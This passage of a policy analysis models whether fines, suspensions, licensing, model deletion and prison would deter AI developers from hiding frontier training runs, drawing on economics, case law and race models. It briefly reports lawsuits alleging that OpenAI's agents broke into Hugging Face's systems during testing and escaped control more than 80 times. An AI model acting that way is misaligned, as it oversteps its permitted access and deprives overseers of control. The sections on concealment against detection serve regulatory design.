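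The larger loss is in sales. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's revenue has grown about 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold since each company passed $1 billion in annual revenue. If the invented developer's revenue triples over the next year, from an annual rate of $20 billion to $60 billion, and a week's delay sets all of this growth back by a week, the developer loses a week of sales at the $60 billion rate and gains an extra week at the $20 billion rate, a difference of about $770 million. Epoch AI cites a press report that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was 40% in 2025. At that margin, the week's delay would cost the developer about $310 million in profit.

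That figure is extreme because it assumes that all the growth depends on when this one model comes out. If only a tenth does, a week's delay costs about $31 million.

These estimates suggest three gains from not reporting to test. A gain of $10 million corresponds to avoiding some safety work and a slight risk of leaks. A gain of $100 million corresponds to avoiding a delay of about three weeks when a tenth of the developer's growth depends on the model. A gain of $1 billion corresponds to avoiding the same delay when all of the growth depends on the model, or a delay of more than seven months when a tenth does. Neither the European duty nor the lapsed American scheme makes a developer wait for permission to train, so the two larger gains arise mainly where a notice could lead to an order to stop or a long inquiry.

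### Break-even rates for four fines

The table applies four formulas from existing laws and bills to the invented developer, as if each punished a failure to report a run. It assumes that the authority imposes the maximum fine for a single violation, and that the daily fine covers the 180 days of the run. It also assumes that the developer is risk-neutral, pays without delay, and keeps whatever it gained.

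| Formula | Maximum fine | Gain of $10 million | Gain of $100 million | Gain of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of compute cost | $50 million | 20% | None | None |
| 3% of revenue | $600 million | 1.7% | 16.7% | None |
| Fixed sum | $1 million | None | None | None |
| $1 million a day | $180 million | 5.6% | 55.6% | None |

"None" means that the fine is smaller than the gain, so hiding the run is profitable even if punishment is certain. No formula deters a developer with $1 billion at stake, however good detection is.

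The percentages are chances of being sanctioned, not of being detected. At the odds of proof and collection in the earlier worked example, a violator who is certain to be detected still has only a 30% chance of paying the fine. A fine with a break-even rate above 30% therefore cannot deter, and the daily fine's rate is above 30% when the gain is $100 million.

Dividing the other rates by 0.3 gives the detection rate at which each fine would deter. If a developer stands to gain $10 million, the authority would have to find about 6% of hidden runs under the revenue-based fine, 19% under the daily fine, and 67% under the compute-based fine. For a gain of $100 million, it would have to find about 56% under the revenue-based fine. The plausible detection rate for a run that a developer keeps out of public view is between 5% and 60%. Only the revenue-based fine, at a gain of $10 million, would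 deter across nearly all of that range. At the same gain, the daily fine would deter across most of the range, and the compute-based fine would not deter anywhere in it.

The compute-based fine is weak because a single run is a small expense for a company the size of Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or $50 million about every eleven hours.

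The fixed $1 million fine suits a duty that is only paperwork, although it looks useless in the table. If the developer would save $66,000 by not reporting, the break-even detection rate is 6.6%.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. It leaves out the $1 billion gain because all of these fines are too small to deter a violation worth that much.

| Change | Fine | Gain of $10 million | Gain of $100 million |
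|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat offence at 30% of compute cost | $150 million | 6.7% | 66.7% |
| 10% of all research and development compute | $500 million | 2% | 20% |
| 20 violations at $1 million each | $20 million | 50% | None |
| Two violations at once, each $1 million a day | $360 million | 2.8% | 27.8% |
| A tenth of the maximum, compute-based | $5 million | None | None |
| A tenth of the maximum, revenue-based | $60 million | 16.7% | None |
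| A tenth of the maximum, daily | $18 million | 55.6% | None |
| 3% of revenue, start-up earning $10 million | $0.3 million | None | None |

Tripling the rate for a repeat offence makes the compute-based fine useful against the small gain, but only for a developer that the authority has already caught once. The fine would also rise if the later run were more expensive. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that pace, a run a year later might cost $1.2 billion, which would make the 30% fine $360 million and the break-even rate for a $100 million gain about 28%. The gain would probably have grown too, which would push the break-even rate back up.

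Broadening the definition of compute cost raises the fine more than the higher rate does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends counting only the training that leads directly to the finished model, excluding discarded branches and repeated computations. Casper and colleagues object that this would let developers leave out substantial parts of their work. They were writing about thresholds, but the same choice affects the size of a fine. If the count covers the $5 billion that the invented developer spent on all its research computing, the 10% fine rises from $50 million to $500 million, nearly as much as the revenue-based fine. A court would then have to decide which experiments belonged to which model, and the developer would dispute each one.

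Counting violations separately makes the fixed sum a deterrent only if there are a great many of them. Each missing document or false statement might count as a violation, but the authority would have to prove 112 violations to deter a $10 million gain at the 9% sanction probability of the earlier example. Two breaches that continue at the same time, such as failing to register and failing to publish a safety plan, double a daily fine, and proving them takes much less effort.

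The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the authority would impose the maximum fine. An authority bringing its first case against a company that hurt nobody has little reason to ask for that much, and the EU's rules require the fine to be proportionate. If the fine were a tenth of the maximum, every break-even rate would be ten times higher. Only two of the five rates in the first table would stay below 100%, and the 55.6% for the daily fine would be unachievable at the odds of proof and collection used above. A developer's lawyers would estimate the likely fine, so a high maximum would soon stop deterring if the authority never came near it.

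The formulas rank differently for a start-up. A company that has raised billions from investors but earns $10 million a year would owe $300,000 under the revenue formula alone. The EU sets the maximum fine at no less than €15 million, but even at that amount the break-even detection rate for a $10 million gain would be roughly 60%. The break-even rates for the compute-based and daily fines are the same as for the large developer, at 20% and 5.6%, as long as the start-up can pay the fines.

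Either of two further changes would give the $1 billion gain a break-even detection rate. If the authority could also take the gain away, the rate would be g/(f + g), which is 62.5% under the revenue formula. If instead the developer's revenue had tripled to $60 billion by the year used to calculate the fine, the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion and the break-even rate would be 55.6%, before any allowance for delay. Both rates are well above what an authority could expect to achieve.

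### A cheap notice and a notice that can halt training

If the probability of a sanction is 9%, the fines needed to offset the three gains are about 0.6%, 5.6% and 56% of the invented developer's yearly revenue. The EU's 3% fine is therefore more than enough to deter the developer from withholding a notice that costs it little, but far too low if the notice could delay it by months.

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos, on national security grounds. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that the suspension lasted 19 days and applied worldwide. If an order stopped all of the invented developer's sales for 19 days, the company would lose about $1 billion in revenue and $420 million in gross profit. An order to stop a training run would hurt the company less at first, because its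 existing products would stay on sale, but it would delay its next product.

Most notices would not lead to such an order, so a developer would weigh its cost by the chance of receiving one:

$$g = c + qH$$

Here c is the ordinary cost of reporting, q is the chance that the report leads to a halt, and H is what the halt would cost. If c is $10 million, H is $1 billion and the authority halts one reported run in 50, the average gain from not reporting, c + qH, is $30 million. The break-even detection rate is then 5% for the revenue-based fine and 16.7% for the daily one. Both rates are three times what they would be if the authority could not halt training.

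A more serious problem, which the average obscures, is that developers know more about their own models than the authority does. A company whose tests found nothing alarming may put its chance of a halt at almost zero, so its gain from not reporting stays near $10 million. A company that has seen its model do something dangerous may put the chance at 50%. Its gain is then $510 million, and the break-even detection rate for the revenue-based fine rises to 85%. The same fine would then get reports from developers with little to hide but not from the developer whose report mattered most.

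A legislature could respond by setting two maximum fines, a moderate one for an ordinary failure to report and a much higher one for cases where a timely report would have given the authority grounds to stop the run. The higher maximum would target the developers with the most to gain from not reporting, but the authority would have to prove what it would have done with information it never received. That burden of proof would make a sanction less likely in the cases where the break-even detection rate is highest.

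## Limits on the size of fines, and sanctions that can replace them

None of the existing formulas would deter the hypothetical developer from hiding a run if it stood to gain $1 billion. A legislature could raise the maximum fine. If the probability of a sanction is 9%, a fine of just over $11.1 billion, more than half of the developer's yearly revenue, would be enough in theory. In practice, there are several obstacles to fines that large, even before they reach that size, and some can make a larger fine deter less than a smaller one.

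### Companies that cannot pay

A fine can take no more than a company owns. The economist Steven Shavell worked out the consequences in a 1986 article on the judgment-proof problem. A company that might cause a loss greater than its assets acts as if the loss were only as large as its assets, and so takes too little care. The same reasoning applies to fines. If a company has wealth w, its expected penalty cannot exceed pw, so no fine can deter a violation worth g unless

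$$w > \frac{g}{p}$$

If a company gains $100 million by not reporting and the sanction probability is 9%, it must be able to pay $1.11 billion for a fine to deter it. A start-up that can pay at most $500 million faces an expected penalty of $45 million, whether the statute sets the fine at $1.11 billion or $1 trillion. A fine would deter the start-up only if the authority raised the sanction probability above 20%.

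The effective limit on a fine is the wealth that the authority could collect. If a developer has bought $5 billion of chips with $4.5 billion of loans secured on them, the lenders are repaid first, which leaves only $500 million for anyone else. When an American company is liquidated, bankruptcy law also ranks most government fines behind the claims of ordinary creditors.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which frontier developers a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt. Trout chose that figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets and revenue in the hundreds of billions, so they could absorb the loss easily, but start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere could not. OpenAI was a doubtful case because it would have had to raise the money from investors, who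 might have withdrawn instead. Trout thought xAI was safer because it controlled a large supercomputer and had Elon Musk's fortune behind it, though a shareholder does not normally have to pay a company's fine.

These figures are from mid-2025, when Trout put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $2 billion, and by April 2026 it was $30 billion. Trout was also considering damages after a catastrophe, and $1.11 billion is about an eighteenth of $20 billion. For a reporting duty, inability to pay is therefore mostly a problem with smaller laboratories and with subsidiaries that own little.

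Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, concluded that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem. This conclusion rests on intuition rather than evidence. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, because the simple model leaves out future profits and everything that founders want besides money. A company with little cash but large expected profits has a lot to lose from bankruptcy, so a fine may deter it more than its accounts suggest. But a fine the company can afford may do little to deter a founder who cares mainly about building a system first.

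Lawmakers could make parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' fines, or require every developer to deposit a bond before training. A bond of $1.11 billion would be about ten times the cost of a threshold-sized run, so it would keep small laboratories out of frontier training. It would also not work against a developer that hid its run from the start, since that developer would not post a bond. Compulsory insurance suits damages better than fines, because a developer whose insurer paid the fine would lose most of its reason to obey.

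### The same fine for a small violation and a grave one

In 1970, the economist George Stigler objected to Becker's case for extreme penalties because a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Such penalties remove what Stigler called marginal deterrence, the incentive to commit a lesser violation instead of a more serious one.

Suppose the most an authority can impose is $600 million, the invented developer's maximum under the revenue formula, and the sanction probability is 9%. A developer that would gain $60 million by hiding its training run will hide it, because the expected penalty is $54 million. It could save another $20 million by skipping safety tests that the law requires. If a single maximum covers both violations, and the authority would discover them together, skipping the tests adds nothing to the expected penalty.

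To make the developer run the tests, the authority would have to set the fine for the two violations together at least $222 million above the fine for silence alone ($20 million / 0.09). With a ceiling of $600 million, the fine for silence could then be at most $378 million, which is an expected penalty of $34 million. The authority would no longer deter developers that stand to gain between $34 million and $54 million from silence.

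A fine large enough to deter everyone would avoid this trade-off, because nobody would be choosing between violations. But gains differ so much between developers that some will probably break the law under any fine a legislature is likely to pass. The FRONTIER Act keeps a gap between its fines by setting the daily maximum for defying an emergency order at ten times the ordinary daily maximum. The authority can also assign more investigators to the more serious violation, which raises the expected penalty without raising the fine.

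### Fines that pay for better hiding

Arun Malik showed in 1990 that, when offenders can respond to a larger fine by spending more on concealment, the best fine may be smaller than the largest one they could pay.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. A developer starts with a 9% chance of paying, and every $10 million it spends on concealment halves that chance. If it spends x million dollars, its total expected cost is

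$$x + 0.09 \cdot 2^{-x/10} \cdot f$$

If the fine is $1.11 billion, the developer minimizes its costs by spending about $28 million on hiding. This cuts its chance of paying the fine to 1.3% and its expected fine to about $14 million, so staying silent costs it $42 million, well below the $100 million that the fine was meant to offset. Each time the legislature doubles the fine, the developer spends another $10 million on hiding to bring its expected fine back to the same level, so staying silent costs only $10 million more. The fine would have to reach about $60 billion before this developer reported its run, and below that level the money it spends on hiding benefits nobody.

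No real developer could keep halving its risk so cheaply, because some forms of concealment are expensive, and paying for them reduces what a developer gains by not reporting. The best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested against their power meter increased the computation needed by about 93%, which would add about $465 million to the cost of a $500 million run. A good detection method can therefore deter some developers even if it never catches anyone, because it makes hiding cost more than reporting.

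A legislature can also punish concealment itself. An authority may be able to prove that a company deleted its logs or lied to an inspector even when it cannot prove how large the run was. The penalty for concealment helps only if it is added to the fine for failing to report. Otherwise, a developer that already expects the maximum fine for not reporting its run has no financial reason to keep its logs.

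### What officials and judges will impose

Even after proving a violation, an authority must be willing to seek the full fine, and a court must uphold it. A fine that closes a company also hurts its staff, its lenders and the businesses that depend on its products. The European Commission's 2006 guidelines on fines in competition cases allow a reduction, in exceptional circumstances, if the fine would irretrievably endanger a company's economic viability. The companies that a deterrent fine would ruin are therefore also the most likely to have it reduced.

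This reluctance can cancel the effect of a higher maximum. In the running example, the authority has a 50% chance of collecting a fine after it proves a violation. If doubling the fine from $600 million to $1.2 billion cut that chance to 20%, the expected penalty would fall from $54 million to about $43 million. A statutory minimum would limit officials' discretion over the amount, but they could still decide not to bring the case.

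The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution also limits penalties by forbidding "excessive fines". The leading case, *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), concerned a failure to report. Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the United States with $357,144 in cash without declaring it. He was entitled to take the money abroad, and he was carrying it to repay a lawful debt, but the law required him to report any sum above $10,000. The government demanded the entire amount. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court ruled that a punitive forfeiture is unconstitutional if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence. The Court found that this forfeiture was, because the sentencing guidelines set a maximum fine of $5,000 and his failure to report had deprived the government only of information.

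A developer that hid a harmless training run would make the same argument. The government could reply that Congress created the duty because the information gives early warning of a serious danger, and that the Court leaves the first judgement of an offence's gravity to the legislature. A high maximum fine in the statute would support that reply. The government could also cite *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a punitive damages case in which the Court accepted that a higher ratio of punishment to harm may be justified when the injury is hard to detect. That reasoning is close to the economists' multiplier, but *Gore* relied on a different part of the Constitution from the one that limits fines, and no court has applied its reasoning to a hidden training run.

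How a court assesses daily fines may matter as much. In 2019, Colorado's Supreme Court considered fines of about $841,000 against Dami Hospitality, a motel operator that had gone without compulsory insurance for its workers. It held that a court should compare each day's fine with that day's offence rather than judge the total. Under that approach, a fine of $1 million a day could be upheld even if it came to $365 million over a year. The Colorado court also held that the Excessive Fines Clause protects corporations, a question the US Supreme Court has left open.

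European law has a similar limit. Article 101 of the AI Act requires fines to be proportionate, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the same of criminal penalties. In *Chmielewski* (2015), another case about undeclared cash, the EU's Court of Justice found that a Hungarian fine of 60% of the money went beyond what was needed to enforce the duty to declare it. The fine was meant to punish the failure to declare, not any crime the cash might be linked to. By analogy, the Commission might struggle to justify a fine for a missing notice by citing the disaster the hidden model could have caused.

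EU courts would probably uphold the existing European maximum, a fine of 3% of turnover, against a developer that deliberately hid a training run. They have long accepted competition fines of up to 10% of turnover and have let the Commission increase them for deterrence. They would probably not uphold a fine of 56% of revenue, which a $1 billion gain would require.

### Watching past violators more closely

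If fines cannot rise, an authority can vary how closely it watches each company. In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why American firms seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time even though inspections were rare and fines were small. In his model, the regulator keeps two lists of firms and seldom inspects those on the first. A firm caught violating the rules moves to the second list, where it faces frequent inspections and higher fines, and it can return to the first only by complying.

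Suppose a developer trains one model a year, gains $100 million each time it hides a run, and faces a maximum fine of $600 million. On the ordinary list, it has a 9% chance of being fined, so if it hides a run it expects to pay $54 million and gain $46 million overall. On the watch list, the chance is 12% and the expected fine is $72 million. A developer thinking only of this year would still hide the run, because it would expect to gain $28 million.

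But suppose also that a year of compliance gives the developer a 50% chance of leaving the watch list, and that it values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. Being on the ordinary list, where hiding pays better, is then worth about $73 million more to the developer than being on the watch list. A 50% chance of that gain next year is worth $33 million today. This is more than $28 million, so the developer reports its run. Without the chance of leaving the watch list, the authority would need a sanction probability of 16.7% to get the same result.

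The scheme gets more reporting out of a limited fine, but this developer still hides its runs whenever it is on the ordinary list. With these numbers, it would spend about 15% of its time on the watch list and report only that share of its runs. That might be a good outcome for a pollution regulator, which cares about total emissions over many years, but it is a poor one for a duty meant to warn the authority about every frontier run, including the first.

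Closer scrutiny can deter the first violation too if being on the watch list is costly in itself. If D is that cost, the developer reports from the start when

$$g < p\,(f + D)$$

If a developer would gain $100 million by not reporting and faces a 9% chance of a $600 million fine, deterring it requires other sanctions, imposed along with the fine, that cause it a loss (D) of more than $511 million. These sanctions can be inspections that slow the work, a refused permit or a suspended project, and they affect the developer even if it has no cash.

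### Orders to stop, and why time may matter more than money

A developer whose investors expect its next model to earn billions can raise money to pay a fine, but it cannot get back a month lost to a suspension. Under the earlier estimates for the invented developer, a week's delay would cost from $31 million, if a tenth of its growth depends on the model, to $310 million, if all of it does. A 45-day suspension would cost it roughly $200 million to $2 billion. If an order stopped its sales instead, within about 27 days the developer would lose gross profit equal to the maximum European fine.

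Suspensions have another advantage when the gain from silence is itself time. Suppose a developer hides a run to avoid a delay of t weeks, and the authority suspends it for T weeks if it is caught. The suspension deters when

$$T > \frac{t}{p}$$

The value of a week affects both sides of this condition equally, so it cancels out, and an authority that suspends the developer doesn't need to know it. An authority that fines the developer has to know whether a week is worth $31 million or $310 million, because a fine that suits the lower figure would be ten times too small for the higher one.

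The multiplier still applies to suspensions, however. At a sanction probability of 9%, an authority would need a 33-week suspension to offset a saving of three weeks. This assumes that every week is worth the same to the developer. A shorter suspension would be enough if the developer fell so far behind that its model was obsolete on release, which is plausible when the median leading model stays in first place for about seven weeks. A longer one would be needed if the developer could continue working on experiments and smaller models during the suspension.

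The FRONTIER Act would allow orders of this kind, but within tight limits. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Wilfully defying an order would be a crime.

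Those limits make sense for an emergency power but make it a weak punishment. One provisional order followed by one final order would last 135 days. With a 9% chance of sanction, the threat of those orders would offset a head start of only about 12 days. The Secretary also could not use the power to punish a developer merely for failing to report, since a hidden but harmless run would present no imminent risk. The same section would apply to developers that had disclosed their runs, so a legislature that wanted developers to report alarming models would need a separate suspension for hidden runs, much longer than any that a developer would face after disclosing.

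### Permission to sell, and companies that need future approvals

Authorities can also keep a model off the market. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This threat is strongest against a company that depends on sales. It does little to deter a laboratory with no customers or a developer that wants the model for its own research.

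A system of licences would go further. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes one for frontier AI, based on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft designs. Before training, the developer would apply for authorization, describing the model, a timetable and the abilities expected at each stage. The regulator would monitor the training run and agree with the developer on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only after it passed these tests.

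A developer in such a system needs the regulator's approval for every new model. If the developer is caught hiding a run, the regulator can refuse or delay the next approval, which gives the developer a reason to comply that fines don't provide. *Certified Safe* recommends that lawmakers consider approval requirements in any system of AI regulation, because they encourage openness and compliance. In the example above, the threatened loss has to be $511 million on top of the fine. A delay of about 16 weeks would cost the developer that much if a tenth of its growth depends on the next model, and 12 days would be enough if all of its growth does.

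Licensing also makes some violations easier to prove. Without it, the authority must show that a released model came from a run above the threshold. A licensing law could instead require developers to produce their training authorization, or prove that they didn't need one, before selling a highly capable model.

The argument has three weaknesses. First, licensing increases the temptation to evade as well as the threat of punishment, because a developer gains more by avoiding an approval process that it expects to be long or uncertain. Second, the regulator must be willing to refuse approval for a popular product when it has caught the company evading, and the company may doubt that it would. Third, a developer could deploy a model without approval, for example inside the company, a problem that *Certified Safe* lists first among its challenges. Withholding permission to sell would not deter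 a developer that never intends to sell its model.

### Deleting the model and taking the profits

An authority could order a company to destroy a model it trained illegally. The US Federal Trade Commission used this remedy on a smaller scale in 2021, when it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models the company had developed with customers' pictures.

Deleting the model would remove the direct benefit of hiding a training run and waste the money spent on it. The invented developer would lose its $500 million run and need another 180 days to repeat it. Its staff would still know which methods had worked, so it would keep the value of the other $4.5 billion or so it had spent on research computing. An inspector also could not easily confirm that the model was gone, since anyone with access could have copied the weights onto a few disks. Deletion would achieve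 nothing if the developer had already published the weights.

Disgorgement fits less well among these sanctions because a company needs cash to give up its profits, so it fails against a judgment-proof developer just as a fine does. There may also be no profits to take. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024, and a court would have trouble finding the profit from one hidden run in the accounts of a company that loses money overall. The court could try to value the advantage from the run instead, but it would again face the difficulty of pricing a few weeks' lead.

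### Prison, personal damages and dissolution

A fine on the company may barely affect the managers who decide whether to report a training run, but personal penalties affect them directly. A company can pay a manager's fine or reimburse it through a bonus, but it cannot serve a prison sentence for him. A prison term also works when the company has no money to pay a fine.

Prosecutors need much stronger evidence for such a penalty. If the criminal standard of proof cut the chance of proving a violation from 60% to 20%, the sanction probability in the running example would fall from 9% to 3%. A manager who expected a $1 million bonus for an early launch would then be deterred only if prison seemed as bad to him as losing $33 million. Many executives would probably think a year in prison was worse than that. But several people may share responsibility for a missing notice, and each could say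 that someone else was supposed to file it. Staff who took part in the concealment would also be less likely to confess, unless the law offered them immunity.

The harshest American proposal is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Anyone who violated or tried to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face "the corporate death penalty". The sponsors' summary doesn't define that phrase, which usually means forced dissolution. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system. Sanders's office announced the plan on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban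 Artificial Superintelligence*, which described the legislation as forthcoming.

Under this plan, a frontier training run would be illegal during the pause even if the developer gave notice of it, so a developer could train only in secret. Dissolving a company can punish its shareholders no more than a fine equal to everything the company owns, because they can lose their investment only once. Dissolution may also do less to stop the work than it seems, because the staff could be working for a competitor within weeks. Trout points out that California does not enforce non-compete clauses, and that more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave for Microsoft when the board dismissed Altman in 2023.

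Stigler's objection applies fully here. If any breach of the pause leads to dissolution, a company that has started a slightly oversized run has nothing more to lose by making it ten times larger. Judges could vary the prison terms, since 20 years is a maximum, but they could not adjust dissolution to the size of the breach. A government might also hesitate to close a company on which many others depend, and developers would take that into account.

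### The California and Florida lawsuits

Two states have asked courts for several of these remedies against OpenAI. Neither case is about a reporting duty, but they show which sanctions prosecutors seek under existing law.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test in July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants injunctions, the return of money gained unfairly, disgorgement, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

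OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement separately. A California appeals court accepted that method of counting against Johnson & Johnson in 2022 and upheld about $302 million in penalties at $1,250 a violation. The injunction probably still matters more to OpenAI than the penalties. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the injunction would force the company to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI,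 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Florida sued earlier and is asking for more. Its suit against OpenAI and Altman, filed on 1 June 2026, seeks damages, disgorgement and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The state also wants Altman to be personally liable for harm to Florida residents. On 28 September, its Attorney General, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction. The proposed terms include bans on developing any AI model "without independent third-party guardrails and approval", offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, and misrepresenting its safety (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026).

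Under the first of these terms, a state circuit judge would in effect create a licensing system for one company. OpenAI would presumably appeal any order that controlled research in other states. Three days before the motion, it had announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models, so at first an injunction would have added little except the power to decide when training could resume. A federal judge had already returned the case to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described the request without mentioning a ruling. No court has found OpenAI liable in the California case either.

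Both states rely on consumer protection and public nuisance laws that apply to every business. The FRONTIER Act would leave such general laws in place, so suits like these could probably continue even if the Act overrode the states' AI safety rules.

The California case also shows how much a severe sanction depends on information. The state alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. An unreported training run would usually have no victim to reveal it. California knows which company to investigate and can issue subpoenas, but it says that OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state.

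Suspensions, refused licences and prison terms, like fines, have to be multiplied by the probability that they are imposed. If an authority has a 1% chance of catching and punishing a hidden run, a one-year suspension amounts to less than four days on average. Stop orders also have to be enforced after a court or regulator issues them. If a developer defies one by training in secret, the authority has to detect the run again, although it now knows whose data centres to inspect.

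## What models of an AI race predict about fines

People who doubt that sanctions can work often argue that a company racing for a very large prize will ignore them. The argument has three premises:

- Most of the prize goes to the company that finishes first.
- Breaking the rule brings the prize closer.
- The penalty is small compared with the prize, or arrives after the race is over.

Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of such races, mostly about companies that skip safety work. A reporting duty is different because silence brings the prize closer only if a report would have led to a delay or a leak. The gain from silence is therefore only part of the prize V. It equals the prize multiplied by d, the amount by which silence raises the company's chance of winning:

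$$g = d\,V$$

### A race between two companies

Suppose two equal companies compete for a prize worth $10 billion. If both report their training runs, or both hide them, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one hides its runs, it gets ahead and has a 60% chance of winning. The table shows what one company can expect to earn, in billions of dollars, when hiding carries no penalty or an expected penalty of $0.5 billion or $1.2 billion.

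| Company | Rival | No penalty | $0.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Reports | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Hides | Reports | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Reports | Hides | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Hides | Hides | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Without a penalty, each company earns $1 billion more by hiding, whatever its rival does, so both hide. With an expected penalty of $1.2 billion, each does better by reporting, whatever its rival does, so both report. The companies switch from hiding to reporting when the expected penalty exceeds $1 billion, which is dV.

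The middle column partly supports the complaint that a fine on all violators leaves their relative positions unchanged. With a fine of $0.5 billion, both companies still hide, both expect to pay, and each still has a 50% chance of winning. But a company decides by comparing its own profit from hiding with its profit from reporting, and a larger fine changes that comparison even if it applies equally to everyone. The complaint holds for a company that cares only about finishing first. A fine would affect such a company only by taking money it needed for the race, so a sanction that delays it would work better.

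At a sanction probability of 9%, the fine has to exceed dV/0.09. The next table shows how quickly that grows.

| Prize | Silence adds 0.1 points to the chance of winning | 1 point | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.11 billion | $1.1 billion | $11 billion |
| $100 billion | $1.1 billion | $11 billion | $111 billion |
| $1 trillion | $11 billion | $111 billion | $1.1 trillion |

Fines become useless when the prize for winning the race is a trillion dollars and not reporting a training run also raises a developer's odds of winning by several percentage points. The size of the prize alone doesn't make them useless. Lawmakers have little control over the prize, but they can reduce the advantage of not reporting by keeping notices quick and confidential.

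A penalty collected after the race can still be large, because the winner is rich by then. Suppose the authority can collect nothing from the loser but can take a share k of the winner's prize V, with sanction probability p. If its rival hides, a company expects 0.5(1 − pk)V from hiding and 0.4V from reporting, so it reports when pk is above 20%, whatever the size of the prize. However, the authority can't take more than the whole prize, so the sanction probability must exceed 20%, more than twice the 9% of the running example. The calculation also assumes that a government could still collect from a company that had just won such a race.

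### How competition pushes safety down

In that example the advantage from breaking the rule was fixed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) lets each team choose how much risk to take. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

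If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the cost balance when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

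The model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. Suppose every team, whether it wins or loses, faces an expected penalty of k(1 − s), proportional to the safety it left out. In equilibrium, teams then choose s = (μ/e)(1/n + k), reaching complete safety once k reaches e/μ − 1/n. The expected penalty for dropping all precautions must therefore be half the prize for the two teams above, and 80% of the prize for five teams. If capability mattered 50% more (μ = 1.5), these figures would fall to 17% and 47%. In this version, the required penalty rises in proportion to the prize, as in the two-company table, and also rises with the number of competitors.

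Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows the other's. When the teams are close, both have a reason to take risks. This is an argument for keeping training reports confidential, so that companies don't learn from them how close their rivals are.

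### Why being found out may not matter in a short race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, included a simple form of detection in their model. Two companies develop AI over W rounds. They share a market worth b in each round, and the first to finish also wins a prize B. A safe company pays a cost c each round. An unsafe company avoids this cost and works s times as fast, but with probability p_r a disaster wipes out everything it has earned. In each round, someone may also discover its unsafe conduct, in which case it loses that round's income but keeps its progress in the race.

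Han and colleagues simulated 100 companies that tended to copy more successful ones instead of calculating the best strategy, and looked at which behaviour spread. Some companies were always safe, some were always unsafe, and some began safe and then copied their opponent's last move.

If the race is short, so that the prize outweighs the income from each round, the companies are collectively better off developing safely when

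$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

but safe behaviour spreads only when

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}$$

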